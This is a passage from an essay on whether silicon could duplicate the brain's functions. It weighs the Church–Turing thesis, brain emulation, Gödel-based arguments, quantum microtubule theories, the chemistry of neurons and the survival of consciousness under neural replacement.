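The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the confusion the Church–Turing fallacy. In The Brains Blog's *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, his colleague Gualtiero Piccinini recounts his astonishment at finding the fallacy in an encyclopedia article on artificial intelligence that he had written himself. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) examined the main arguments that use the Church–Turing thesis to support the view that inner computations explain our mental capacities. He found them unsound and concluded that the view is an empirical hypothesis that must be supported by evidence about minds.

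The physical versions of the thesis are bolder. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) calls one of them Thesis M: a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can calculate from finite data and a finite program. This is false if "machine" includes devices that could not exist in our world, so its defenders restrict it to machines that obey actual physical laws. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the broader principle that the argument about brains needs. It is that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist with finite resources, not just calculating machines.

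By "perfectly," Deutsch meant that the simulating computer, which could be a quantum computer, must match the distribution of the system's outputs but need not predict each one, according to *Simulation Quantization* (2014). Turing had used the same idea in 1950 to answer the objection that the nervous system varies continuously while a digital computer moves in steps. He imagined asking a differential analyser, a continuous calculating machine, for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict its exact answer, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, such as 0.55 for 3.14 and 0.06 for 3.16. A questioner would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

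If Deutsch's principle is true, a universal computer can perform every function of the brain, provided that "function" means what the brain does and not what it is like to have one. But the principle is a conjecture, and much of the case for it is that nobody has found a physical process that clearly violates it. The defender has therefore replaced one argument from an unsuccessful search with another. The new argument is stronger because physicists have tested their laws far more thoroughly than neuroscientists have recorded brains, so d is higher, but it still doesn't produce certainty. In the comments on an essay about brain emulation in The New Atlantis, a physicist argued that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a sufficiently powerful computer, quantum if necessary, can simulate it. That argument assumes the conjecture is true. The essay's author replied that, because quantum mechanics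 may be indeterministic, we don't yet know whether computable functions can capture the physical world.

### Why "computable" does not mean "affordable"

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points out that the original thesis leaves out time. A task counts as computable even if a computer would need longer than the age of the universe to finish it. The argument about brains becoming uncompetitive, however, depends on computers finishing soon enough to be useful.

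Computer scientists have a stronger conjecture, the extended Church–Turing thesis, that does cover time. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) states it as the claim that any reasonable model of computation can simulate any other with at most polynomial overhead. The number of steps may grow to a fixed power of the original number, such as its square or cube, but not exponentially. Polynomial overhead can still make a simulation too slow to be practical. A Turing machine with several tapes may need on the order of T³ steps to simulate T steps of a machine with ordinary random-access memory. At a billion steps per second, a job of a million steps takes a thousandth of a second, but if the number of steps is cubed, it takes about 32 years.

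*Computing over the Reals* applies the extended thesis to physical systems and asks whether any robust system is hard to simulate numerically. "Robust" excludes cases such as a coin toss, which is virtually impossible to simulate because the slightest difference in the throw can change the result. This doesn't mean coins can do something computers can't, since a computer can also produce heads half the time.

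In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee (2011) doubted that simulating a brain would ever be practical. His example was proteins, chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. Biologists knew the components and much of the chemistry, yet he thought computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes. He noted that the general problem is believed to be NP-hard, a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Readers objected that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, which nature doesn't solve either.

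The readers turned out to be closer to right than Lee. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. But it learned to do this from proteins whose shapes were already known, and it doesn't follow the physics of folding step by step. In the terms used for brains, it is a simulation and not an emulation. Lee's more general point still holds, because knowing all the parts of a system and the rules by which they interact doesn't guarantee that the behavior of the whole can be predicted with little computation.

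### Hanson's signal processor

The economist Robin Hanson makes an argument in Overcoming Bias' *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a reply to an earlier post by Lee, that would also deal with much of the cost if it works. A signal processor is a system designed to maintain a certain relation between its inputs and outputs. It has vastly more physical degrees of freedom (ways in which its parts can vary) than its signals use. It would do its job badly if every jolt or change of temperature altered the signals, so its designer has to keep them largely independent of everything else. Hanson calls this decoupling. Evolution put brains under heavy pressure to process signals, so it too must have decoupled their signals. Someone who wants to copy a brain therefore needs to identify only its signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs, and can ignore the rest of the physics.

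He drew support from artificial ears, which work without a detailed physical model of the natural ear, and from the fact that brains tolerate disruption. People can still do most jobs after a knock on the head, or after taking moderate amounts of a drug that interferes with their neurotransmitters. His main claim was that emulations could replace human workers in most of the economy, and an emulation that worked as well as a mildly drugged brain would be good enough for that.

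The builders would not have to understand thought either. Hanson told Horgan, in an interview in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that they need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, not why this works at higher levels. The artificial network that learned to predict a model neuron's spikes fits his account well, although the size it needed suggests that the signals inside a single cell are complex.

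A post at Econlib (2012) calls Hanson's theories of minds as signal processors "eccentric tautologies". That would be fair if he applied the term to anything with inputs and outputs, because then calling the brain a signal processor would predict nothing. But decoupling predicts that researchers should be able to disturb most physical details of a neuron without much effect on what the brain does.

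### Whether the brain has a clean signal layer

In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, the post that prompted Hanson's response, Lee had already questioned whether nature decouples anything so neatly. Lee observed that one computer can emulate another because people designed both. An engineer wrote a specification that lists exactly which details matter, so the emulator can ignore the rest. No one wrote a specification for the brain, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out. Lee expected the resulting small errors to build up, as they do in weather forecasts.

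Hanson's answer, that natural selection did the designing, meets only part of this. Selection favours brains that work reliably, which is a good reason to expect resistance to random disturbance, but not to expect signals that are few or easy to separate from the chemistry that keeps a cell alive. If a by-product of metabolism happened to help regulate a circuit, evolution could use it, and it would then be a signal too. Hanson admits that nobody knows how many signal dimensions the brain has, and that emulation gets harder as the number rises. A reader of one of his later Overcoming Bias posts noted that only a perfect signal processor would separate its signals completely from the rest of its physics.

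The drug evidence is also mixed. It shows that brains tolerate some chemical changes, but a drug that alters someone's mood or perception also identifies a chemical that the copy would have to include. The New Atlantis essay makes the sensible point that errors at the level of cells may cancel out as noise or add up to wild differences in behaviour, and that nobody yet knows which details are safe to omit. Its example is the "cat-scale" brain simulation that made news in 2009, which ignored everything below the level of the neuron without justification. The essay notes that, with a still cruder model of the neuron, the same computer could have run a "human-scale" simulation that was no more meaningful.

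Lee's comparison with the weather is weaker than it looks. A forecast fails if it puts the rain in the wrong place, but a copied brain need not do exactly what the original would have done. One of his readers remarked that he didn't care whether his copy chose cornflakes or porridge three months later, as long as it kept enough of his characteristics. Errors that change only particular choices could leave the copy a competent person, but errors that disturb the mechanisms that keep the brain stable could lead to something like a seizure. A modeller would have to test which kind occurs.

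In a reply to a reader, Lee also suggested that strong AI, if it ever came, would come from understanding the brain at a high level and writing new software to do the same things. His objection to copying brains therefore doesn't rule out matching their performance.

### Turing's wager

Both Hanson and Lee assume that researchers will be able to look inside the brain. Turing warned in his 1950 paper about how little they might learn from its behaviour alone. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies in a thousand years to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. At one reply every two seconds, a thousand years would yield about 16 billion replies, out of some ten million billion possible ones.

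Later writers call this Turing's wager and apply it to neuroscience. In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) read Turing as arguing that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years to produce. They grant that scientists can now measure activity inside the brain and that supercomputers can test thousands of candidate equations per second. But someone still has to think of the candidates, and the Manchester program alone may have more of them than there are atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that the task is very slow, though not impossible.

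Turing drew a different conclusion from the program. In his reply to people who denied that laws govern human behaviour, he used it to show that a system can follow strict rules that no observer would ever discover. Thwaites and colleagues end by quoting "We have searched enough" from that reply, but omit the next sentence, "There are no such laws." In the full passage, Turing defends the idea that people are a sort of machine.

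The wager is also an unusually hard case, because Turing presumably wrote his program to be unpredictable, whereas people predict one another's behaviour every day. Someone who could open the Manchester computer and copy its 1,000 units of storage would have a working duplicate without understanding any of the program, which is roughly what Hanson hopes to do with brains.

But the example shows how small d can be for an observer who can only watch. Suppose Turing had made the program behave oddly for a single input. An investigator who tested numbers at random for a thousand years would have less than two chances in a million of finding it. Reading the stored program would reveal it much sooner. Neuroscientists can look inside the brain, but they do not yet know which of its physical details they would have to examine.

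## Proposed exceptions: noncomputable thought, quantum effects and living chemistry

Some philosophers and scientists believe that no possible program could duplicate certain human abilities. Others accept that a program could, but doubt that anyone could afford to run it. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a survey of 14 objections to conscious machines, and it applies equally to abilities unrelated to consciousness. A real impossibility would refute the argument's second premise, that there is no function silicon cannot duplicate. A prohibitive cost would leave that premise true in principle but undermine the later steps, which require someone to build the hardware and sell its services.

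### Gödel's theorem and the mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system." If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, which makes the sentence true.

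In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded that no machine could be a complete model of a mind.

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and of starting assumptions.
2. Someone could write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system. The theorems of that system would be the statements that the machine can produce as true.
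3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, the system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so her mind is not that machine.

Giving the machine the missing sentence as an extra axiom creates a new system with a new Gödel sentence. A machine that kept adding such sentences automatically would still follow a finite rule, so the resulting system would have a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist has to name one machine and stick to it, after which Lucas finds a sentence it cannot prove. Turing had objected that a person could triumph over only one machine at a time, never all at once. Lucas replied that one failure by each machine was enough, because he wanted to show that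 minds are different from machines, not that minds are better.

The problem is in the fourth step. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To assert the sentence itself, the person must also know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to model her own mind, she must know that her own reasoning is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if she is such a system, she cannot prove hers either. Lucas himself reported that the logician Hartley Rogers and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised this difficulty before he published.

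Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". In standard logic, a system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, whereas people usually give up a belief when they notice that it leads to a contradiction. He added that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. But a resolution to remove contradictions doesn't show that none remain, and an indispensable assumption may still be false. Lucas himself recalled that naive set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* mentions two ways an inconsistent mind could avoid believing everything. The contradiction might lie so deep that the person never reasons from it, or the person might use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

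In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out another difficulty, also described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A person can construct a system's Gödel sentence only if she understands the system well. If a mind runs on a program too complicated for anyone to understand, nobody will ever find its Gödel sentence, and the mind could be a machine without our being able to tell. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help with the search. This is fair in principle, but it gives up the idea that a person can simply look at a machine's Gödel sentence and see that it is true.

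People also seem to have blind spots of the same kind. Whiteley (1962), replying to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, called his argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Anyone else can see that this sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. It would be odd to conclude that other people have a mental power that Lucas lacks.

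The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and gave it a new form in 1994. The new version starts from the assumption that a formal system, F, captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound. If I add to F the assumption that I am F, the enlarged system is sound too, so I can see that its Gödel sentence is true. But on the original assumption, I am that enlarged system, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that no formal system captures my reasoning.

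The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the flaw in Penrose's argument is the claim that I know my reasoning to be sound, because this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction Penrose found is no reason to reject the assumption that I am a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error only 11 years later. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count. McDermott found this too vague, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

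*Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024) makes the idea more precise with an idealised mathematician whose statements eventually settle down, so that only the settled ones have to be sound. It defends this as a reasonable hypothesis because mathematical knowledge seems to stabilise on the truth. But the mathematician must also be able to assert that her settled statements are sound, and in practice she cannot know which of her present beliefs she will never retract. Readers of Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem, for example, presumably thought the matter settled.

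Other work weakens the third step. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) distinguishes Gödel's formula for consistency from consistency as the mathematician David Hilbert understood it, which concerns the derivations a system actually produces. It claims that Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers, can verify its own consistency in Hilbert's sense. If this is right, a machine would still be unable to prove Gödel's formula, but that inability would matter less than Lucas supposed.

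In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas and Penrose need a reason to reject the second possibility, and human confidence in mathematics is not a strong one.

The best-known argument against mechanical minds, Lucas's Gödel argument, would not single out silicon even if it succeeded. Lucas defined a machine as something whose behaviour follows from its parts and their rules, whatever it is made of. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might stop being predictable in this way and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then say that its builder had created a mind, so he accepted that one might be built from electronic parts.

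### Quantum effects in microtubules

If human thought can't be computed, some physical process in the brain must be impossible to compute too. Penrose looked for such a process in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and it collapses into one of them when someone measures it. Penrose proposed that superpositions also collapse on their own. *Time-Irreversible Quantum-Classical Dynamics of Molecular Models in the Brain* (2025) explains that, in this theory, gravity makes a superposition of states with different masses unstable, so it collapses after a definite interval. Penrose held that this collapse was not a computation.

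The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the quantum process might happen in microtubules, tiny tubes made of the protein tubulin that help give cells their shape. In Orch OR, the theory he developed with Penrose, tubulin molecules enter superpositions and influence one another until the whole arrangement collapses. The result affects other proteins in the cell and eventually the strength of its synapses, which would give the quantum process some control over when neurons fire.

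The obvious problem is decoherence, the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings. Brains are warm and wet, whereas engineers usually keep quantum computers very cold to protect them from decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^-13 seconds. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, ten billion times longer. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski recalculated this estimate with different assumptions about the material's electrical properties and how well it shields the quantum states. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) treats their result as evidence that coherence may last long enough to influence neurons.

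*On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos, 2025) puts the time at around a millionth of a second, which is ten million times Tegmark's estimate but still only a thousandth of the length of a spike. The estimate depends on the paper's own model, in which the inside of a microtubule behaves like a high-quality cavity that traps electromagnetic waves. The paper proposes testing this model by looking for a characteristic splitting in the light that microtubules absorb, and by probing them with entangled waves of electrons on a metal surface. Experiments like these are more useful than further calculations, because the two sides disagree mainly about the inputs to the calculations.

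Establishing the theory would require showing that superpositions are long-lived and that they affect how neurons fire in a way that ordinary chemistry could not. The neuroscientist Stanley Klein complained that Penrose never identified any change in a synapse that required quantum mechanics, and noted that Penrose conceded that neural firing is classical. Quantum effects in the brain would by themselves be little evidence that silicon cannot match it, because transistors depend on quantum effects too.

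It would be even harder to show that the collapse is noncomputable. An experimenter can only record a finite number of outcomes, and for any finite list there is a program that reproduces it. A noncomputable process might therefore look just like a random one, which a computer can imitate with a source of random numbers. Physicists could still have reason to believe in noncomputable collapse if a well-tested theory required it, but no such theory exists. The main reason for believing in it has been the argument from Gödel's theorem. McDermott and Chalmers said that Penrose's physics has little support once that argument fails, although Penrose thought there were independent grounds for his physics.

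If microtubules do perform quantum computation, a brain would be harder to copy on ordinary chips, because simulating a large quantum system on them can take exponentially more time. Other hardware might still work. Mavromatos and colleagues describe microtubules as carrying out operations like those of logic gates, and a large enough quantum computer could presumably perform the same operations. Quantum computers could not reproduce Penrose's noncomputable collapse, because they cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer cannot compute given enough time. But Penrose attributes the collapse to gravity, which acts on silicon as well as on tubulin. If nature does contain such a process, engineers could try to build a device that uses it.

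### Continuous values and noise

The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, as do the concentrations of chemicals around it and the timing of its spikes. A digital computer must round these values because it stores each one with a finite number of digits. Campero and colleagues cite evidence that brains use such fine differences. For example, the exact timing of spikes may carry information about smells. They also cite Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that for some differential equations, the kind physicists use to describe continuous change, no digital computer can compute the exact solution. If the brain relied on solving such an equation exactly, it would do something that no program could.

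Noise makes it unlikely that the brain relies on voltage differences too small for a computer to represent. As an illustration, a voltage might vary over a range of 100 millivolts, with random fluctuations of about 1 millivolt. The rest of the brain could then distinguish only about 100 levels, and seven binary digits are enough to label them all. With 16 digits, a computer can divide the range into 65,536 steps of about 0.0015 millivolts, more than 600 times smaller than the fluctuations. If the same neuron received the same input twice, its two responses would differ by far more than the rounding error.

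The philosopher Jobst Landgrebe and the ontologist Barry Smith raise a related objection based on chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly, so a computer's rounding errors eventually make its predictions useless. They argue that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions among the brain, body and environment, and that a computer can only approximate these. Extra precision helps little, because if errors double every tenth of a second, each additional binary digit keeps the simulation accurate for only another tenth of a second.

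But noise grows in a chaotic system just as rounding errors do, so a second run of the same brain would also diverge from the first. A copy only needs to produce the same range of behaviour with about the same probabilities, as Turing's digital machine did when it imitated the differential analyser's answers for π. The copy's programmer can add random fluctuations of the right size. Noise also makes Pour-El and Richards's result mostly irrelevant to brains, because the result concerns exact solutions. A brain whose voltages fluctuate at random can't hold or depend on a value with infinitely many decimal places.

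The reply assumes that the fluctuations are noise. Some of what looks random to researchers may be a signal they have not yet decoded, and a coarse model would lose it. A finer model, with more digits or shorter time steps, would capture it. Only a signal with infinite precision would be lost in every digital model, and it is hard to see how living cells could send or read one. Campero and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot.

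An analogue requirement would not rule out neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates features of the nervous system. Some of these chips use continuously varying currents, and most of them are made of silicon. The objection, if it succeeded, would therefore count against digital computers, not against silicon.

### Cao on replacement parts

The chemistry of living cells is a more serious candidate. Putnam argued in 1967 that creatures with very different brains, such as mammals, reptiles and molluscs, can share mental states such as hunger and pain (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and it is then natural to suppose that silicon could have such states too. In a 1980 version of neural replacement, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn supposed that each chip had the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He wrote that the patient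 would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as before.

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that a chip replacing a neuron could be quite simple if neurons only exchanged spikes, but that they also respond to several other chemical signals. One is nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse and can carry signals from blood vessels to axons. Others are ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and adenosine and guanosine, whose effects only partly overlap. The chip would need sensors for all of these and a supply of whatever the original neuron released.

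The substitute would also need to interact with glia. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. Cao also counts a neuron's internal changes among its outputs, because they affect how it responds later. She adds that the relevant unit may be smaller than a cell, since a single dendrite can produce a local spike and release neurotransmitter while rarely affecting the rest of the neuron. The substitute would have to do all this at the right speed, because a slow response can be as bad as a wrong one.

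Each requirement excludes some materials, and Cao thinks that together they exclude almost everything that isn't much like a neuron. Similarly, she argues, although the brain's pinkish-grey colour has no function, there is plausibly no set of green materials with all the chemical properties a working brain needs. We can imagine a green duplicate, or one in silicon, only because we ignore how chemistry works in our world.

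A chip could instead calculate what the molecules would do. Cao thinks this would quickly become impractical, and notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. This is a strong objection to tracking every molecule, but it does not show that a modeller would have to. To reproduce the effects of nitric oxide, for instance, a program might need only its concentration in each small region and the rules for how it spreads, just as a weather model uses air pressure and ignores individual molecules. Whether similar shortcuts exist for the brain's proteins is an empirical question.

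Cao's case is stronger against replacing neurons one at a time than against copying a whole brain. A chip surrounded by living cells must release real nitric oxide, because its neighbours cannot respond to a number in the chip's memory. In a brain that runs entirely on a computer, the neighbours are also part of the program and can respond to that number. Moravec's layer-by-layer surgery would therefore face this chemical problem at every boundary between chip and tissue.

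Cao limits her claim to the whole collection of states and processes in an ordinary mind. She is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties of the brain will matter for them. She cites artificial networks that reproduce parts of vision and hearing. The fruit fly model fits this pattern, since it reproduced feeding and grooming with nearly all the chemistry left out but could not learn.

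Models of larger circuits offer little guidance because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, they still largely omit neuromodulation. Chemical signals are very hard to record, so the omission is not evidence that modellers have found the chemistry unimportant.

### Chirimuuta on the cost of copying

Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, offers a general reason to expect that the details matter. She sets aside what a computer could do with unlimited resources and asks what people could feasibly build. She calls a system's functions practically medium independent if there is a formal description of the system that accounts for everything it is known to do and that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material. For a brain, the description must account for all its known cognitive abilities. If no description meets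 both conditions, the system is practically medium dependent.

Most computers pass this test. One old type of analogue calculator uses a metal disc to compute integrals, and a rigid plastic disc would work just as well. But a computation that doesn't depend on its material in principle may still depend on it in practice. Nobody could build a version of Charles Babbage's mechanical computer big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word, for example. In Chirimuuta's view, current models of the brain fail in one of two ways. Artificial neural networks need little enough computation to run on silicon, but they leave out too much to reproduce more than a few of the brain's abilities. A description that included all the relevant molecules might account for every ability, but running it would take far too much computation.

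Chirimuuta's main argument is that evolution probably left no description between these extremes for a modeller to find. She illustrates it with a forearm used to send signals. If only two positions count, up and down, the arm carries one bit of information. If the angle counts, it carries more, such as four bits when the receiver can tell 16 angles apart. The second code carries more because it exploits a particular property of arms, the range of angles they can take, and this also makes it harder to transfer to a candle or a shoe.

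Nervous systems evolved under heavy pressure to save resources in this way, because large ones help animals survive but neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and run. A signalling system needs the fewest resources when it uses what its material already does. According to work by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin that Chirimuuta cites, most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that need little energy, and neurons use spikes, which need more, only for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Many signalling pathways closely resemble ordinary metabolic pathways, presumably because they evolved from them.

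A digital computer works in the opposite way. Its designers make almost all of its physical properties irrelevant, so that only two ranges of voltage matter, and then use more resources, such as cooling fans, to keep the other properties from interfering. This makes the computer easy to program and its functions easy to move to other hardware. Natural selection would not have favored using resources for either advantage. If a brain's material details were irrelevant to what it does, Chirimuuta argues, it would be wasting most of its capacity to carry information, and such a wasteful brain could not have evolved.

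She concludes that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She uses the term for a machine that has the whole range of human abilities, including understanding and consciousness, because it runs an approximation of the brain's own algorithms. She thinks the only feasible route is to build with living cells, which is far beyond present technology.

The philosopher Zoe Drayson objects that this misunderstands computation. She accepts that the brain's material affects how it processes information, but argues that a computation is a formal procedure, which can run on anything with enough structure. Chirimuuta replies that a scientist's ability to write a simplified formal model of a brain does not show that the brain carries out a formal procedure. She adds that even if it does, other implementations are irrelevant if they would need a data centre the size of Asia.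 The second reply is stronger because it does not depend on whether the brain carries out a formal procedure.

Chirimuuta and Hanson both start from the fact that natural selection shaped brains to process signals, but they reach opposite conclusions. Hanson thinks selection must have separated the signals from the rest of the brain's physics to make them reliable, while Chirimuuta thinks it must have mixed them together because separation takes a lot of resources. Both pressures are real, and Chirimuuta accepts that brains must limit electrical cross-talk and unwanted chemical reactions. Every such limit makes some physical details irrelevant. In a 2018 passage that Cao quotes, she wrote that living systems keep their functions stable through constant disturbance, and that scientists therefore need descriptions at a level above the individual cell. If a description at that level captured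 everything the brain does, it could be the practical one that she later argued we should not expect.

There is also some evidence that simplification does less harm than she expects. In work she cites, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues compared a detailed model of part of the visual cortex with an extremely simplified one, and the simplified model did surprisingly well. The comparison covered one area and a limited set of measurements, so it cannot settle what simulating a whole brain would require.

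The main gap in the argument is that it does not estimate how much efficiency would be lost by copying a brain in another material. It gives good reason to think that such a copy would waste some resources, but engineers could accept one that used ten times the resources of an efficient design, though not a trillion times. Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody has made the necessary estimates. She also does not claim that brains are optimal, only that a design independent of its material would be far less efficient.

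### Reaching the same performance by other means

Machines without the brain's chemistry can already do many things that once required a brain. Language models, for example, hold conversations without any counterpart to nitric oxide or astrocytes. They use much more power than a brain, but they show that an ability can depend on chemistry in people and not in machines. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" form of intelligence, and objects only to the idea that they capture the human kind.

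Her argument therefore applies to a functional match and gives little reason to doubt a performance match. It also doesn't show that silicon must be inefficient at the same tasks, because engineers can exploit silicon's own properties as evolution exploited those of cells. Chirimuuta notes that today's largest AI models arguably depend on the properties of specialised chips in this way.

She does suggest that the missing chemistry might limit performance in one area, learning. The brain's ability to change with experience depends on chemical processes that artificial networks leave out, and she finds it unsurprising that these networks learn at very different rates from animals. The difference is real, but it has other possible explanations, such as that an animal inherits the results of long evolution while a network usually starts from random settings. This part of her case would fail if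 machines without any chemistry learned from as little experience as children do, and it would become more plausible if they kept falling short despite many changes of design.

Her second condition makes such tests harder to interpret, because it requires a copy to account for every known ability of the brain. A critic could always find one more small difference and call the machine incomplete.

### Refuted, unsupported and open

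The argument from Gödel's theorem fails because it requires us to know that our own reasoning is consistent, which nobody knows. Human thought might still be noncomputable for some other reason. The claim that brains depend on infinitely precise quantities also fails, unless living cells are free of noise.

The claim that microtubules perform quantum computation is unsupported. Experiments could support it by detecting long-lived superpositions in living neurons and then showing that disrupting only the superpositions changes how the neurons fire. The claim of noncomputable collapse is weaker, because it would also need a new theory of physics.

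It is still unclear how much of the brain's chemistry a copy must include and what resources that would require. Neither Cao nor Chirimuuta has identified a chemical process that a computer could not simulate in principle, but they do give a reason to doubt that a copy detailed enough to be faithful would be practical to build. Chirimuuta proposes to start by estimating the computation needed to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a single neural circuit.

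## Whether consciousness would survive in silicon

Suppose engineers built a silicon copy that did everything a woman's brain does. It would still be unclear whether the copy felt anything. Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to be her, for instance when she tastes chocolate. If consciousness is one of her brain's functions, the copy has it too. But if it is not a function, engineers could duplicate every function and still leave it out. The argument's first premise, that there is no function silicon cannot duplicate, would then be true but would not support the conclusion that silicon can match the brain's conscious experience.

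The loss would also be hard to detect, because the copy would claim to be conscious just as she does. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues compare the main theories of consciousness and report no consensus on how to measure it, even in living things. They built a statistical model that combines a user's confidence in each theory with evidence about a particular machine. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the user's favoured theories and reading of the evidence. They present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate. Experts' expectations vary too. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

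### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that consciousness would survive is a pair of thought experiments in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defended the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious one has the same kind of experiences. A description of a system's functional organisation lists its components, the states each can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on one another and on inputs, and how they produce outputs. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thought that describing a brain at the level of neurons would probably be enough. He called two systems functional isomorphs if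 they have the same functional organisation and are in corresponding states.

Chalmers accepted that we can imagine a functional duplicate of the brain that has no experience, but denied that the laws of nature allow one. Intuition is a poor guide to which systems are conscious. The philosopher Ned Block had noted that the population of China could in principle organise itself like the neurons of a brain, and found it absurd that this would create a mind. Chalmers answered that a mass of neurons does create a mind, even though that seems just as odd.

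The fading qualia argument assumes that such an isomorph exists and shows what would follow.

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, has no experiences.
2. A chip can replace any one of Chalmers's neurons and do the same local job, so that the rest of his brain carries on as before.
3. Repeated replacements therefore give a series of beings that runs from Chalmers to Robot. They all have the same organisation, so they all say the same things.
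4. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes in a single step or fades gradually.
5. If it vanishes in a single step, replacing one neuron can extinguish a whole field of vivid experience. No known fundamental law contains such a jump.
6. If it fades, some being in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
7. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

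Chalmers imagined a being partway between a human brain and a silicon one, called him Joe, and put him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. In ordinary life, abilities fade along with experience, and people who are dropping off to sleep do not think they are wide awake. Joe, however, can still tell every shade of red from every other.

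In Searle's earlier version of the operation, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, but hears his own voice tell the doctors that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's head could produce the horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly claim that the chips had formed the belief that he was going blind. If the replacements really leave everything else unchanged, this reply is convincing, and a patient who lost his visual experience would mistakenly believe that he still had it.

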